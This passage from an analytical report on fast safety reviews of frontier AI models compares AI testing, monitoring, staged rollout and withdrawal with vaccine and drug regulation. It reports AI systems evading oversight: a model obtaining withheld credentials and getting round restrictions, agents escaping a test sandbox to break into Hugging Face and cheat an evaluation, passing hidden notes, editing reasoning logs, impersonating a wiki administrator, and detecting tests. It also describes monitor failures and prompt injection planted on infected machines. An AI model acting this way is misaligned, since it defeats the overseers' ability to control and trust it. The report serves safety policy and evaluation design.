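The company said in April that it would repeat the review for future models, rehearse it beforehand, and run more tests inside the tools its staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, covers Mythos 5 and includes a section on the review process before internal deployment. This suggests that the one-day experiment had become an established procedure. It is less clear whether later reviews also lasted 24 hours, or whether Fable 5 and the 5.2 versions went through the same review. The report also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

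Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring during internal deployment again caught rare misbehaviour. In testing, the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task, but it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A newer model can therefore improve on the faults reviewers found last time and still need a fresh review.

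### The reports of shortened testing at OpenAI

People argued about hurried reviews of frontier models before Mythos Preview existed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers of its o3 model were getting less than a week. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

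OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. This is a reasonable answer for failures that appear in short tests, because the detection formula depends on the number of tests rather than the number of days. It is a weaker answer to the tester of GPT-4, because people exploring an unfamiliar model need time to think of questions and follow up strange results, and automated tests contain only questions that somebody has already thought of.

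Review periods have not simply become shorter since then. OpenAI gave METR four weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, and by late 2026 the debate had shifted to how long companies should wait before using a new model themselves.

### The waits that companies and critics proposed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in AI research. It may lengthen this wait over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and would let a qualified agency extend that period. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

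These waits are meant mainly to slow AI development. Companies already use AI to help build AI, and Amodei fears that models could come to build their successors without people understanding or intervening. A wait interrupts that cycle each time a new model appears. It also gives reviewers time to find faults.

The 14-day wait would slow AI development only modestly. Gould and Bostock forecast a delay of about one month from this wait and about four months from a 60-day one. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland (2026) breaks the delay down by stage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

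| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Both forecasts use models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation. Lifland also estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, and thinks this estimate may be slightly too low.

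Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar judgement with a simpler calculation. If a model that nobody can stop is six generations away, and all research halts for 14 days at each generation, the total delay is 84 days. The forecast delays are shorter largely because they allow for research continuing during each wait. Häggström thinks a company that believes its work could destroy the world should stop, whether or not its rivals do. Lifland would also prefer a pause followed by international negotiation, but regards the 14-day wait as useful practice.

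If holding a model back from AI research for two weeks delays a company by only about a month over several years, a better review may be worth the wait. Even so, BNN Bloomberg links Anthropic's choice of the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

### Which faults more days would reveal

When testing for rare failures in short tasks, reviewers can use more computers instead of more days. At the 9,600 half-hour tests a day assumed earlier for the hospital agent, they would complete 134,400 tests in 14 days and 864,000 in 90. If they saw no failures, they could rule out failure rates above about one in 45,000 after 14 days and one in 288,000 after 90. Ruling out rates above two in a million would take 156 days, or 16 days with ten times as many computers. A company with enough computing power could therefore fit much of a long review's testing for these failures into a short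 review.

Adding computers can't make up for a short review when a fault takes time to develop. A model that keeps notes from one task to the next might act on a mistaken note a week later. A project that takes four days of continuous work can't fit into a one-day review, even if reviewers run a thousand copies. Wang lists long tasks, memory and swarms (many copies of a model working together) as sources of faults that short tests tend to miss, and suggests that the minimum wait should perhaps grow as models become more capable.

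Reviewers also need days. They have to read the flagged transcripts and design new tests to work out whether an odd result is a fault in the model or in the original test. More people can speed up some of this, but a second question often depends on the answer to the first. If reviewers find something serious, the developer needs time to correct it. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times because of what it saw in internal use, and the final version behaved much better.

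Extending the review would help much less with failures that a model avoids whenever it detects a possible test, or that only outside users would provoke. The extra time is useful only if someone is testing the model.

The two rules also differ in what people may do with the model during the wait. Wang's rule forbids ordinary work with it, which protects the company's systems but removes the varied everyday tasks that exposed the faults in Mythos Preview. Anthropic's 14-day rule bars only research on making future models more capable, so staff can use the model for other work and monitors can learn from it, but the company's systems are exposed from the first day. A company could allow ordinary tasks during the wait while withholding the means to do lasting damage, such as credentials for important systems and permission to publish outside the company. Monitors could still see the model try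 to get round a restriction, and most of its attempts would fail. But Mythos Preview had obtained credentials that Anthropic meant to withhold, so reviewers would have to test those restrictions before relying on them.

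## Monitoring, pausing and withdrawing after approval

A fast approval is less dangerous if somebody can reverse it before the product does much harm. For that to happen, someone who sees a problem has to report it, someone else has to be obliged to investigate, a threshold has to trigger a pause, and the seller has to be able to withdraw the product. All of these steps were tested with two COVID-19 vaccines in spring 2021, and most of them worked. AI developers have some of the same steps in place, but several are weak, and some AI systems can't be withdrawn at all.

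### Six cases in seven million doses

The Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines can cause a rare disorder that can kill within days. Blood clots form, often in the veins that drain the brain, while the number of platelets (the cells that help blood to clot) falls.

No trial of realistic size could have shown this reliably. Johnson & Johnson's main trial gave the vaccine to about 22,000 people. At the rate later found in American data, about 3.2 cases per million doses, the expected number of cases was 22,000 × 3.2 / 1,000,000 = 0.07, so the trial had about a 7% chance of seeing any. It would have needed more than 900,000 vaccinated people for a 95% chance. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused the disorder more often, at about 15 cases per million first doses in Britain, but only about 12,000 people had received it in the trials behind its first approval. Those trials had about a one in six chance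 of including a case.

In the Johnson & Johnson vaccine trial, a 25-year-old man developed a clot and bleeding in the brain, and the company paused the trial for eleven days in October 2020. The investigators found no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible and resumed the trial. That was reasonable, because a single case of a disease that also occurs in unvaccinated people is very weak evidence that the vaccine caused it.

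On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that American clinics stop giving Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Among more than 6.8 million doses, they knew of six cases of clots in the brain's veins combined with low platelets, all in women aged 18 to 48, one of whom had died. The agencies were reacting more to this combination than to the number of cases. Clots in the brain's veins affect perhaps ten people per million every year without any vaccine, so 6.8 million people would have two or three cases in any two weeks. But ordinary cases seldom come with low platelets, and European doctors had just described the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine.

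The two agencies could call the pause because vaccinators had reported serious illnesses to a national database, as the emergency authorisation required, and the agency staff responsible for reading the reports had done so. The pause lasted ten days. Doctors now knew what to look for, and by 23 April the count had risen to 15 cases, three of them fatal, in about 8 million doses. The pause also let the agencies warn doctors against using heparin, the usual treatment for clots, because it could make this disorder worse.

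The vaccine returned with a warning about the risk to women under 50, which was about seven cases per million. As more evidence came in, the CDC advised people in December 2021 to prefer other vaccines, and in May 2022, after 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted this one mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. The FDA revoked the authorisation in 2023 at the company's request.

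Europe's response was less orderly. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on 11 March 2021, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain had followed by 15 March. Three days later the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries soon resumed, though Denmark never did. Britain kept using the vaccine throughout, but on 7 April it advised people under 30 to take a different one.

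### Stopping rules inside a trial

While a trial is running, a data monitoring committee, a small independent group of doctors and statisticians, reviews the results for each treatment, which the investigators can't see. It advises the people running the trial whether to continue, change or stop it.

The more often a committee looks at a trial's data, the more likely it is to see an alarming or exciting difference that is due only to chance. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the committee would stop the trial at any look where the difference passed the usual test, which has a 5% false positive rate. With five looks, the chance of a false result is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. Statisticians therefore set a stricter standard for the early looks. The table gives three common rules for a trial with five looks. At each look, the committee considers stopping only if the probability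 of a difference at least as large as the one observed arising by chance is below the value in the table.

| Look | O'Brien–Fleming rule | Pocock rule | Haybittle–Peto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 5 (final) | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes it almost impossible to stop a trial at the first look at the data, when a handful of patients can swing the result. Committees usually accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit. They also treat any rule as a guide, since a cluster of strange deaths can matter before it is statistically significant.

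A committee can also act quickly when asked. On 4 June 2020 Britain's medicines regulator asked RECOVERY's committee to look at the hydroxychloroquine results. The committee told the investigators to examine the data themselves, and they announced the next day that the drug had not worked.

The same arithmetic applies to monitoring an AI system. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and reviewers have agreed to tolerate an average of one wrongly deleted record a day. If they pause the agent whenever it wrongly deletes three or more records in a day, they will pause it by chance about once every 12 days, and staff will soon start ignoring the rule. If they wait for five, a false pause will happen about once every nine months. But if the true rate rises to five a day, a threshold of five still has a 44% chance of missing the change on the first day. Neither threshold is obviously right,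 but it matters more that somebody chooses one before launch, because afterwards the people who depend on the agent will have reasons to explain away each deletion.

### What a pause costs

A pause delays doses and may also frighten people. Polls in late April 2021 found that fewer than half of American adults trusted the safety of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, compared with about two-thirds for the two main alternatives. In a YouGov survey in March 2021, 55% of Germans and 61% of French people called AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe, up 15 and 18 points since February. In Britain, where vaccination continued, 77% still thought it was safe.

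These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of the pauses. News of deaths would have worried people anyway, politicians in France and Germany had already cast doubt on AstraZeneca's vaccine, and Britain had helped to invent it. American vaccinations fell after mid-April, but by then many of the people most eager for a dose had received one, and Johnson & Johnson supplied less than 5% of the total. The pauses fairly clearly coincided with a loss of trust in particular products, but the evidence that they put many people off vaccination altogether is much weaker.

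The harm from the delay itself depends mostly on the alternatives. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19, while causing seven cases of the clotting disorder. If those women took a different vaccine the same week, the pause did almost no harm. South Africa suspended the vaccine on the same day as the United States, but had no alternative because it was the only one the country was giving to its health workers. It resumed on 28 April. A hospital that pauses an AI tool is in a position similar to South Africa's if it has let its old procedure lapse.

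### How far anyone can rely on AI monitoring

For an AI system, the first sign of a problem usually comes from logs, the stored records of what people asked and what the system did. Nobody can read millions of logs, so developers use other software to search them for problems. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes monitoring that reads logs after the event from measures that block an action before it happens, such as classifiers (programs that flag or stop dangerous requests) and sealed environments. Reading logs afterwards works for faults that build up or recur, but it is too late to prevent immediate damage, such as the model deleting a database.

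*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is the best outside assessment of this monitoring. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this is correct, mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

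This should worry a hurried reviewer, because limited ability is a safeguard that disappears as models improve. If monitoring is weak, there is much less to prevent harm after a quick approval of a more capable model.

The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR says that after the company's comments it made only minor wording changes and clarifications and changed some of its methodology, without altering any conclusion. If a reviewer sees only the company's own case and still finds it inadequate, that criticism is, if anything, stronger than one from a reviewer who went looking for faults.

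Monitoring can also stop working unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A simple precaution is to send a harmless imitation of a dangerous request through the live system every day and check that the monitoring flags it. This would expose a complete failure within a day, but finding a partial gap might require many different imitations.

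Companies also do not always switch the monitoring on. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests run without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

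In the Hugging Face case, the agents also tried to modify the records of their reasoning, according to Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. Manning's colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to read the agents' records "super, super unreliable". A system's logs are poor evidence if the system can edit them, so they should go to storage it can't reach.

Thorough logs that show nothing alarming don't prove that a model is safe. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle avoid acting, or act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months, because it could not risk being caught. The company thinks this is very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and it gives its experience with earlier models less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger jump than usual. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which studied the most capable internal models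 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

### Staged access

Developers can limit the damage from a missed fault by starting with few users. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview first, so the serious incidents that the one-day review had missed happened where the company could watch them.

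Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks and will eventually handle a million tasks a day. If the company releases it to everyone at once, it will fail this way about 70 times in the first week. If 1% of users get it first, the company can expect 0.7 failures that week and has about an even chance of seeing any. In a second week with 10% of users, it can expect seven. If the company notices them and stops there, it will have allowed seven or eight failures instead of 70. This schedule makes most users wait two weeks, which may be too long in an emergency, but two one-day stages would still expose far fewer people than a full release, provided somebody reads the results between the stages.

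The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Norway gave AstraZeneca's vaccine to many working-age health staff and found five cases of the clotting disorder among about 130,000 people, or 38 per million. Britain had started with older people, who get the disorder less often, and by the end of March 2021 had found 79 cases in about 20 million doses, or four per million. Even 20 million closely monitored doses in one group gave Britain little information about the risk to another. Similarly, security specialists using a model to repair software may never trigger failures that an overworked hospital clerk would trigger on the first day.

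### Reporting deadlines

If the company running a system sees something seriously wrong, it may have to tell the authorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares some of the new rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

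| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
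| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. But the European deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report. A company that is aware of an incident may also stay silent when no rule clearly covers it. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated one of its administrators, using a Cyrillic letter that looks almost the same as the Latin one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before anyone announced it.

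A report is also useful only if the recipient can act on it. The FDA and CDC read the vaccine reports and could recommend a pause. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's law requires companies to report incidents but gives the state no comparable power to take a model off the market. None of these rules sets a number of incidents that requires a pause.

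China's guidelines for generative AI services, updated in September 2025, sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, recommend automated real-time monitoring, and call for providers to assess their own response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues think China's preparation for emergencies remains underdeveloped. They propose that developers commit in advance to specific safeguards that would apply once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. For a crisis deployment, the same idea would mean agreeing beforehand which incidents require a pause, and who must pause the system if the developer is slow to do so.

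### Rolling back a bad version

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can usually undo an update by switching users back to the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began the rollback three days after the launch and finished about a day later. The update had passed its formal tests, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

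Four days is quick by medical standards, and the older version was ready because millions of people had been using it a week earlier. A hospital that introduces its first AI system in an emergency has no earlier version to return to, only the procedure that staff used before. A rollback also can't undo harm that has already happened. If an agent has sent patients' records to the wrong address, restoring the previous model doesn't retrieve them. If the older checkpoint had the same fault, rolling back may not make users any safer.

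### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice the whole public lost access, probably because a company that signs up customers online can't easily check their nationality.

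The grounds for the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were vague. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, adds that the restrictions followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that nobody had told the company why. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of a serious danger that they could not describe in public or whether the dispute was partly political.

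*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began returning on 1 July, so users had gone without the models for about 19 days. The order covered only the two newest models, and users could switch to an older model or a competitor's. For most of them this was probably just a nuisance, since they had managed without Fable 5 until recently. A business that had already rebuilt its software around the model would have had more trouble, and more businesses would have been in that position if the order had come a year after the launch.

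FAI, a think tank on the right, and the Center for American Progress, one on the left, both supported the view that the government now licenses frontier models in all but name (*What Should Be Done*, 2026; *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Conner's October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders could not tell which models the unpublished framework covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

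Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) gives more weight to the harms of such limits, arguing that they threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. It cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI at first released only to organisations that the government had vetted. Nineteen days without two models can hardly have changed who leads in AI. The greater harm may come from customers abroad who now know they can lose access to an American model overnight, and who choose a less capable model because it can't be withdrawn that way.

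The episode shows that a government can quickly withdraw a frontier model from the public if the model runs on the computers of a company it has power over, but not that the government can recognise when to do so. In the vaccine pause, the agencies published the number of cases, the symptoms and the evidence for lifting the pause, and doctors treated patients differently afterwards. In this case, the public didn't learn what had triggered the withdrawal or what had changed by 30 June, so other developers didn't know what to correct in their own models.

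### When withdrawal comes too late

The number of failures that happen before anyone can stop a system is roughly

uses per day × failure rate × days until it stops.

If a system is used a million times a day and fails once in every 100,000 uses, about 30 failures will occur if it is stopped after three days. If the company takes two days to report the problem and does nothing until the authorities respond, about 20 of those failures will occur before anyone outside the company hears of it. Staged access reduces the number of daily uses, while monitoring and rollback shorten the time before the system is stopped.

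If the developer publishes the model's weights, the last figure has no limit. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, copy them and remove the safeguards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after the developer has lost control. Such controls may reduce how many people use a dangerous model, but they don't remove the copies people already have. An order like the one in June would have done little about copies of Fable 5 already on computers abroad.

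Other harms happen too quickly for anyone to respond. The clotting disorder appeared one or two weeks after the injection, and doctors who recognised it could treat it. By contrast, a model can do damage in a single answer by explaining how to make a weapon, and an agent with the right permissions can wipe a hospital's records in seconds. The company can use monitoring to learn what happened and help protect the next patient or hospital, but only a check before approval or an automatic block could have protected the first.

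A hospital can gradually lose the ability to pause an AI tool as it comes to depend on it. In the first week, staff can switch a new tool off and go back to paper. After a year, the hospital may have cut the jobs of the people who did the work by hand, and a pause could then cause more deaths than the fault. The manager who has to order the pause will understandably ask for one more day of evidence. Regular practice without the tool keeps a pause feasible, though it takes time that staff in a crisis would rather spend on patients.

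Reviewers can defer a check only if they know that monitoring would catch the fault and staff could stop the system in time. Testing that response is therefore a core check. Before approving a system, reviewers can stage a harmless fake incident and measure how long it takes for the alarm to reach a named person, for that person to stop the system, and for staff to carry on without it. If this takes six hours, any fault that could do serious harm within six hours needs either a full check before approval or a block that doesn't wait for a human.

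Publishing a model's weights requires the strictest review, because every serious danger has to be checked before anyone can download them. An emergency is seldom a good reason to rush these checks. If a hospital or relief agency urgently needs a new model, the developer can run it for them on its own computers and decide whether to publish the weights after the emergency is over.

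## A 72-hour AI review worked through, and the limits of the medical comparison

Prominent people have proposed approving AI models the way regulators approve medicines. In May 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying a process for releasing models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in October (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

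One argument for requiring approval before sale is that it produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can't sell without approval also has a stronger motive to comply than one that can budget for fines. But companies produce only the evidence that a regulator asks for. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 had been through a study of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

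The argument against review is that delay kills people too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter post, says the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europe did, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The post cites estimates that this and related delays cost thousands of lives a year. It adds that officials get blamed for a harmful drug but not for deaths that occur while a good one awaits approval, and lists better hospital cybersecurity among the benefits that AI approval would delay. This argument is strong against a review that takes years, but much weaker against one that takes three days.

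### How AI models differ from medicines

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that drug approval works because the regulator can define the product exactly, knows most of the ways it might do harm, and can see the company's tests. They think frontier models meet these conditions poorly, though they expect this could change. Their doubts apply to a fast review as well as a slow one.

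Unlike a drug, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1, and each company's newest model scored highest in its family. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently because of it.

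The best reply is to build tests from real work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of these replays to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, though the worst errors were about tenfold. For agents, a second model simulated the computer systems so that nothing real could break, and a program built to distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance. The method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also needs records of similar work, which may not exist for a new kind of emergency.

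The lack of consent is harder to fix, because people in a trial normally agree to take part, whereas people affected by an AI system often don't know it exists. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an experiment on the public without the checks that medicine introduced after its own scandals. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) accepts that developers can learn things from testing in real settings that they can't learn in a laboratory, but finds that ethical oversight of this testing is absent or imperfect.

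However, imposing an untested system on everyone doesn't involve consent either. A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) argues that people are wrong to object to an experiment without consent while accepting an untried policy imposed by somebody powerful. Medicine also has a procedure for running trials on patients who can't consent, for example because they are unconscious. Under the US rule *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR), an ethics committee may approve a trial without consent if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients themselves might benefit. The researchers must consult the communities involved, publish the plan and its risks beforehand and the results afterwards, and set up an independent monitoring committee. Hospitals could copy most of this for AI, but they would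 have to consult patients before an emergency, because there is no time during one.

A drug trial starts with a few people, while a company can release a model to millions on the first day. That difference is partly a matter of choice, since the company could also start small. But even then, a model's failures would tend to happen at the same time. Patients taking the same drug may respond differently because their bodies differ, whereas an agent deployed in forty hospitals that run the same software could make the same mistake in all of them within an hour.

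Ethics committees also have legal authority. If one refuses a trial under the American emergency rule, it must give written reasons, and the sponsor must pass them to the FDA and to any other committee considering an equivalent study. This prevents a researcher from quietly trying another committee. AI reviewers mostly lack both legal authority and an agreed standard. The Cato Institute, which dislikes FDA-style approval, thinks the current American vetting of AI models may be worse, because companies have no public standard to meet and no way to appeal.

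Medicine didn't start with these powers. Carpenter and Ezell recount that the American law of 1906 let officials remove drugs only after they were on sale. The law required review before sale from the 1930s and proof of effectiveness from 1962. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, would instead start by licensing AI engineers and having them write shared standards. Hospitals facing an attack can't wait for new legal powers or professional licensing, but they can agree among themselves not to admit any AI agent that a named outsider has refused.

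Finally, a model can be copied. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug does little harm on a shelf, while a thief could take an unreleased model and run it. Copying also helps reviewers, who can run a thousand copies at once and finish more trials in a day than a drug company could in years. But running more copies doesn't help them decide which failures to look for, whereas toxicologists have studied liver damage for decades. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) adds that a drug has a stable composition, while an AI system may change with updates, retraining or new surroundings, so a result from last month may describe a different product.

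These differences suggest that AI reviewers should copy medicine's procedures (a written plan, an outsider who can refuse, an expiry date) but should not be as confident as medical reviewers are that a product will behave the same way after passing its trials.

### An illustration: hospitals under attack

This case is invented, as are its numbers, except those calculated from others. Criminals are using flaws in widely used software to break into hospitals' computers and lock them. A group of 40 hospitals wants to use a developer's unreleased AI agent to find and repair the flaws. The agent would make about a million changes in 30 days, and the hospitals want it running in 72 hours.

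| Hours | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Written request, with its limits |
| 4–8 | Build copies of hospital systems and rehearse the tests |
| 8–30 | Core checks, in parallel |
| 30–48 | Independent reader examines the results and runs further tests |
| 48–60 | Time for one correction and a repeat of the affected tests |
| 60–64 | Decision, with written reasons |
| 64–72 | Hospitals prepare; the agent starts in two of them |

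The request is one or two pages long and lists the exact checkpoint, the 40 hospitals, the kinds of machine the agent may change, the permissions it needs and the date it must stop. It also gives the reasons why neither the hospitals' engineers nor an already released model can do the job. If a released model could make most of the repairs, the request would be much less urgent.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers specify unacceptable outcomes before arguing that a system is safe. In this case, those outcomes might be the agent entering a network outside the 40 hospitals, altering patients' records, or interrupting a device that is treating someone.

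Clymer and colleagues also distinguish arguments that a system's controls prevent it from doing serious harm from arguments that the system is trustworthy enough not to. The second kind may need fundamental research, which can't be finished in 72 hours. The reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the controls and assume that the agent might misbehave.

### The core checks

The largest check is a set of 20,000 test runs. In each run, the agent makes one repair on a copy of a hospital computer, and software checks whether it still works and whether anything else changed. If each run takes half an hour and 1,000 are done at once, all 20,000 take ten hours.

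Other teams work at the same time. One plants false instructions on the infected machines, because the attackers control those machines and could use them to try to take over the agent. Another runs 300 tasks in which the agent lacks a permission it needs, because Claude Mythos Preview most often tried to get round restrictions in that situation. A third tries 2,000 repairs on machines connected to bedside equipment such as drug pumps. Engineers also restore several computers from backup and time how long it takes to stop the agent.

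Suppose all 20,000 ordinary repairs succeed. By the 3/*n* rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/20,000, or about one in 6,700. In a million changes, that would be 150 failures.

The hospitals have to be able to find and repair that many. At full scale the agent makes about 33,000 changes a day, with up to five failures among them. If the monitoring software wrongly flags one change in 1,000, engineers receive about 38 alarms a day. At half an hour each, these take 19 hours, which is enough work for two or three people. If it wrongly flags one in 100, they receive about 340 alarms and need more than 20 people, whom hospitals under attack are unlikely to have. The reviewers should therefore measure the false alarm rate during the same ten-hour run. They should also expect the software to miss some failures. If it detects 90%, it will miss 15 of the 150, so every machine needs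 a backup before the agent changes it.

### What the independent reader does

A public agency appointed the independent reader before the attack, and neither the developer nor the hospitals can overrule the reader's refusal. The reader's staff start with the runs that software marked as odd. If software marked 1% of 20,000 runs, six people can read those 200 records in about 11 hours, at 20 minutes per record.

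The reader also writes the case against approval. Clymer and colleagues recommend examining such a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case, as if the system were on trial. This is especially useful in a rushed review, because everyone else involved has spent two days trying to get the agent approved.

Suppose that in 6 of the 2,000 tests on bedside equipment, the agent restarted a pump while it was delivering a drug. If the plan included 20,000 changes to such equipment, about 60 patients might have their treatment interrupted. The reader doesn't need to refuse the whole request over this, because the hospitals can put bedside equipment on a part of the network that the agent's account can't reach and have technicians repair it by hand. Those repairs will take longer.

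A different finding should lead to refusal. Suppose that in 2 of the 300 tests with a missing permission, the agent found an administrator's saved password and used it to enter the simulated network of a hospital outside the group. If one change in 100 involves a missing permission, a million changes would include 10,000 such situations and, at the same rate, about 67 intrusions. The stronger reason to refuse is that every other condition, including limits on where the agent is used, assumes it stays where the hospitals put it.

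The developer may say it has corrected the fault and ask for a retest. But another 300 clean tests would rule out only rates above 1%, and the fault appeared in 0.7% of tests the first time. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the reviewers would need 30,000 tests, which take 15 hours with 1,000 running at once, and only 12 hours remain for corrections. The reader should refuse, put the reasons in writing, and send them to anyone else who might receive the same request. The developer can apply again the next day.

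### The decision and the follow-up

If the only serious finding is the one about pumps, the reader approves the agent for ordinary computers and servers. The agent works in two hospitals on the first day, ten on the second and all 40 from the third. It makes each new kind of change in one hospital and waits an hour before repeating it elsewhere, which limits the damage from a mistake that would otherwise be repeated across hospitals. The hospitals publish a short notice for patients and staff that explains what the agent does and where to report problems.

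Any one of the unacceptable outcomes stops the agent everywhere. For lesser failures, such as a computer that needs restoring from backup, the reader sets the limit at ten in a day. If the true rate were five a day, the highest rate consistent with the tests, the agent would reach this limit by chance about once a month. That seems a tolerable number of false stops.

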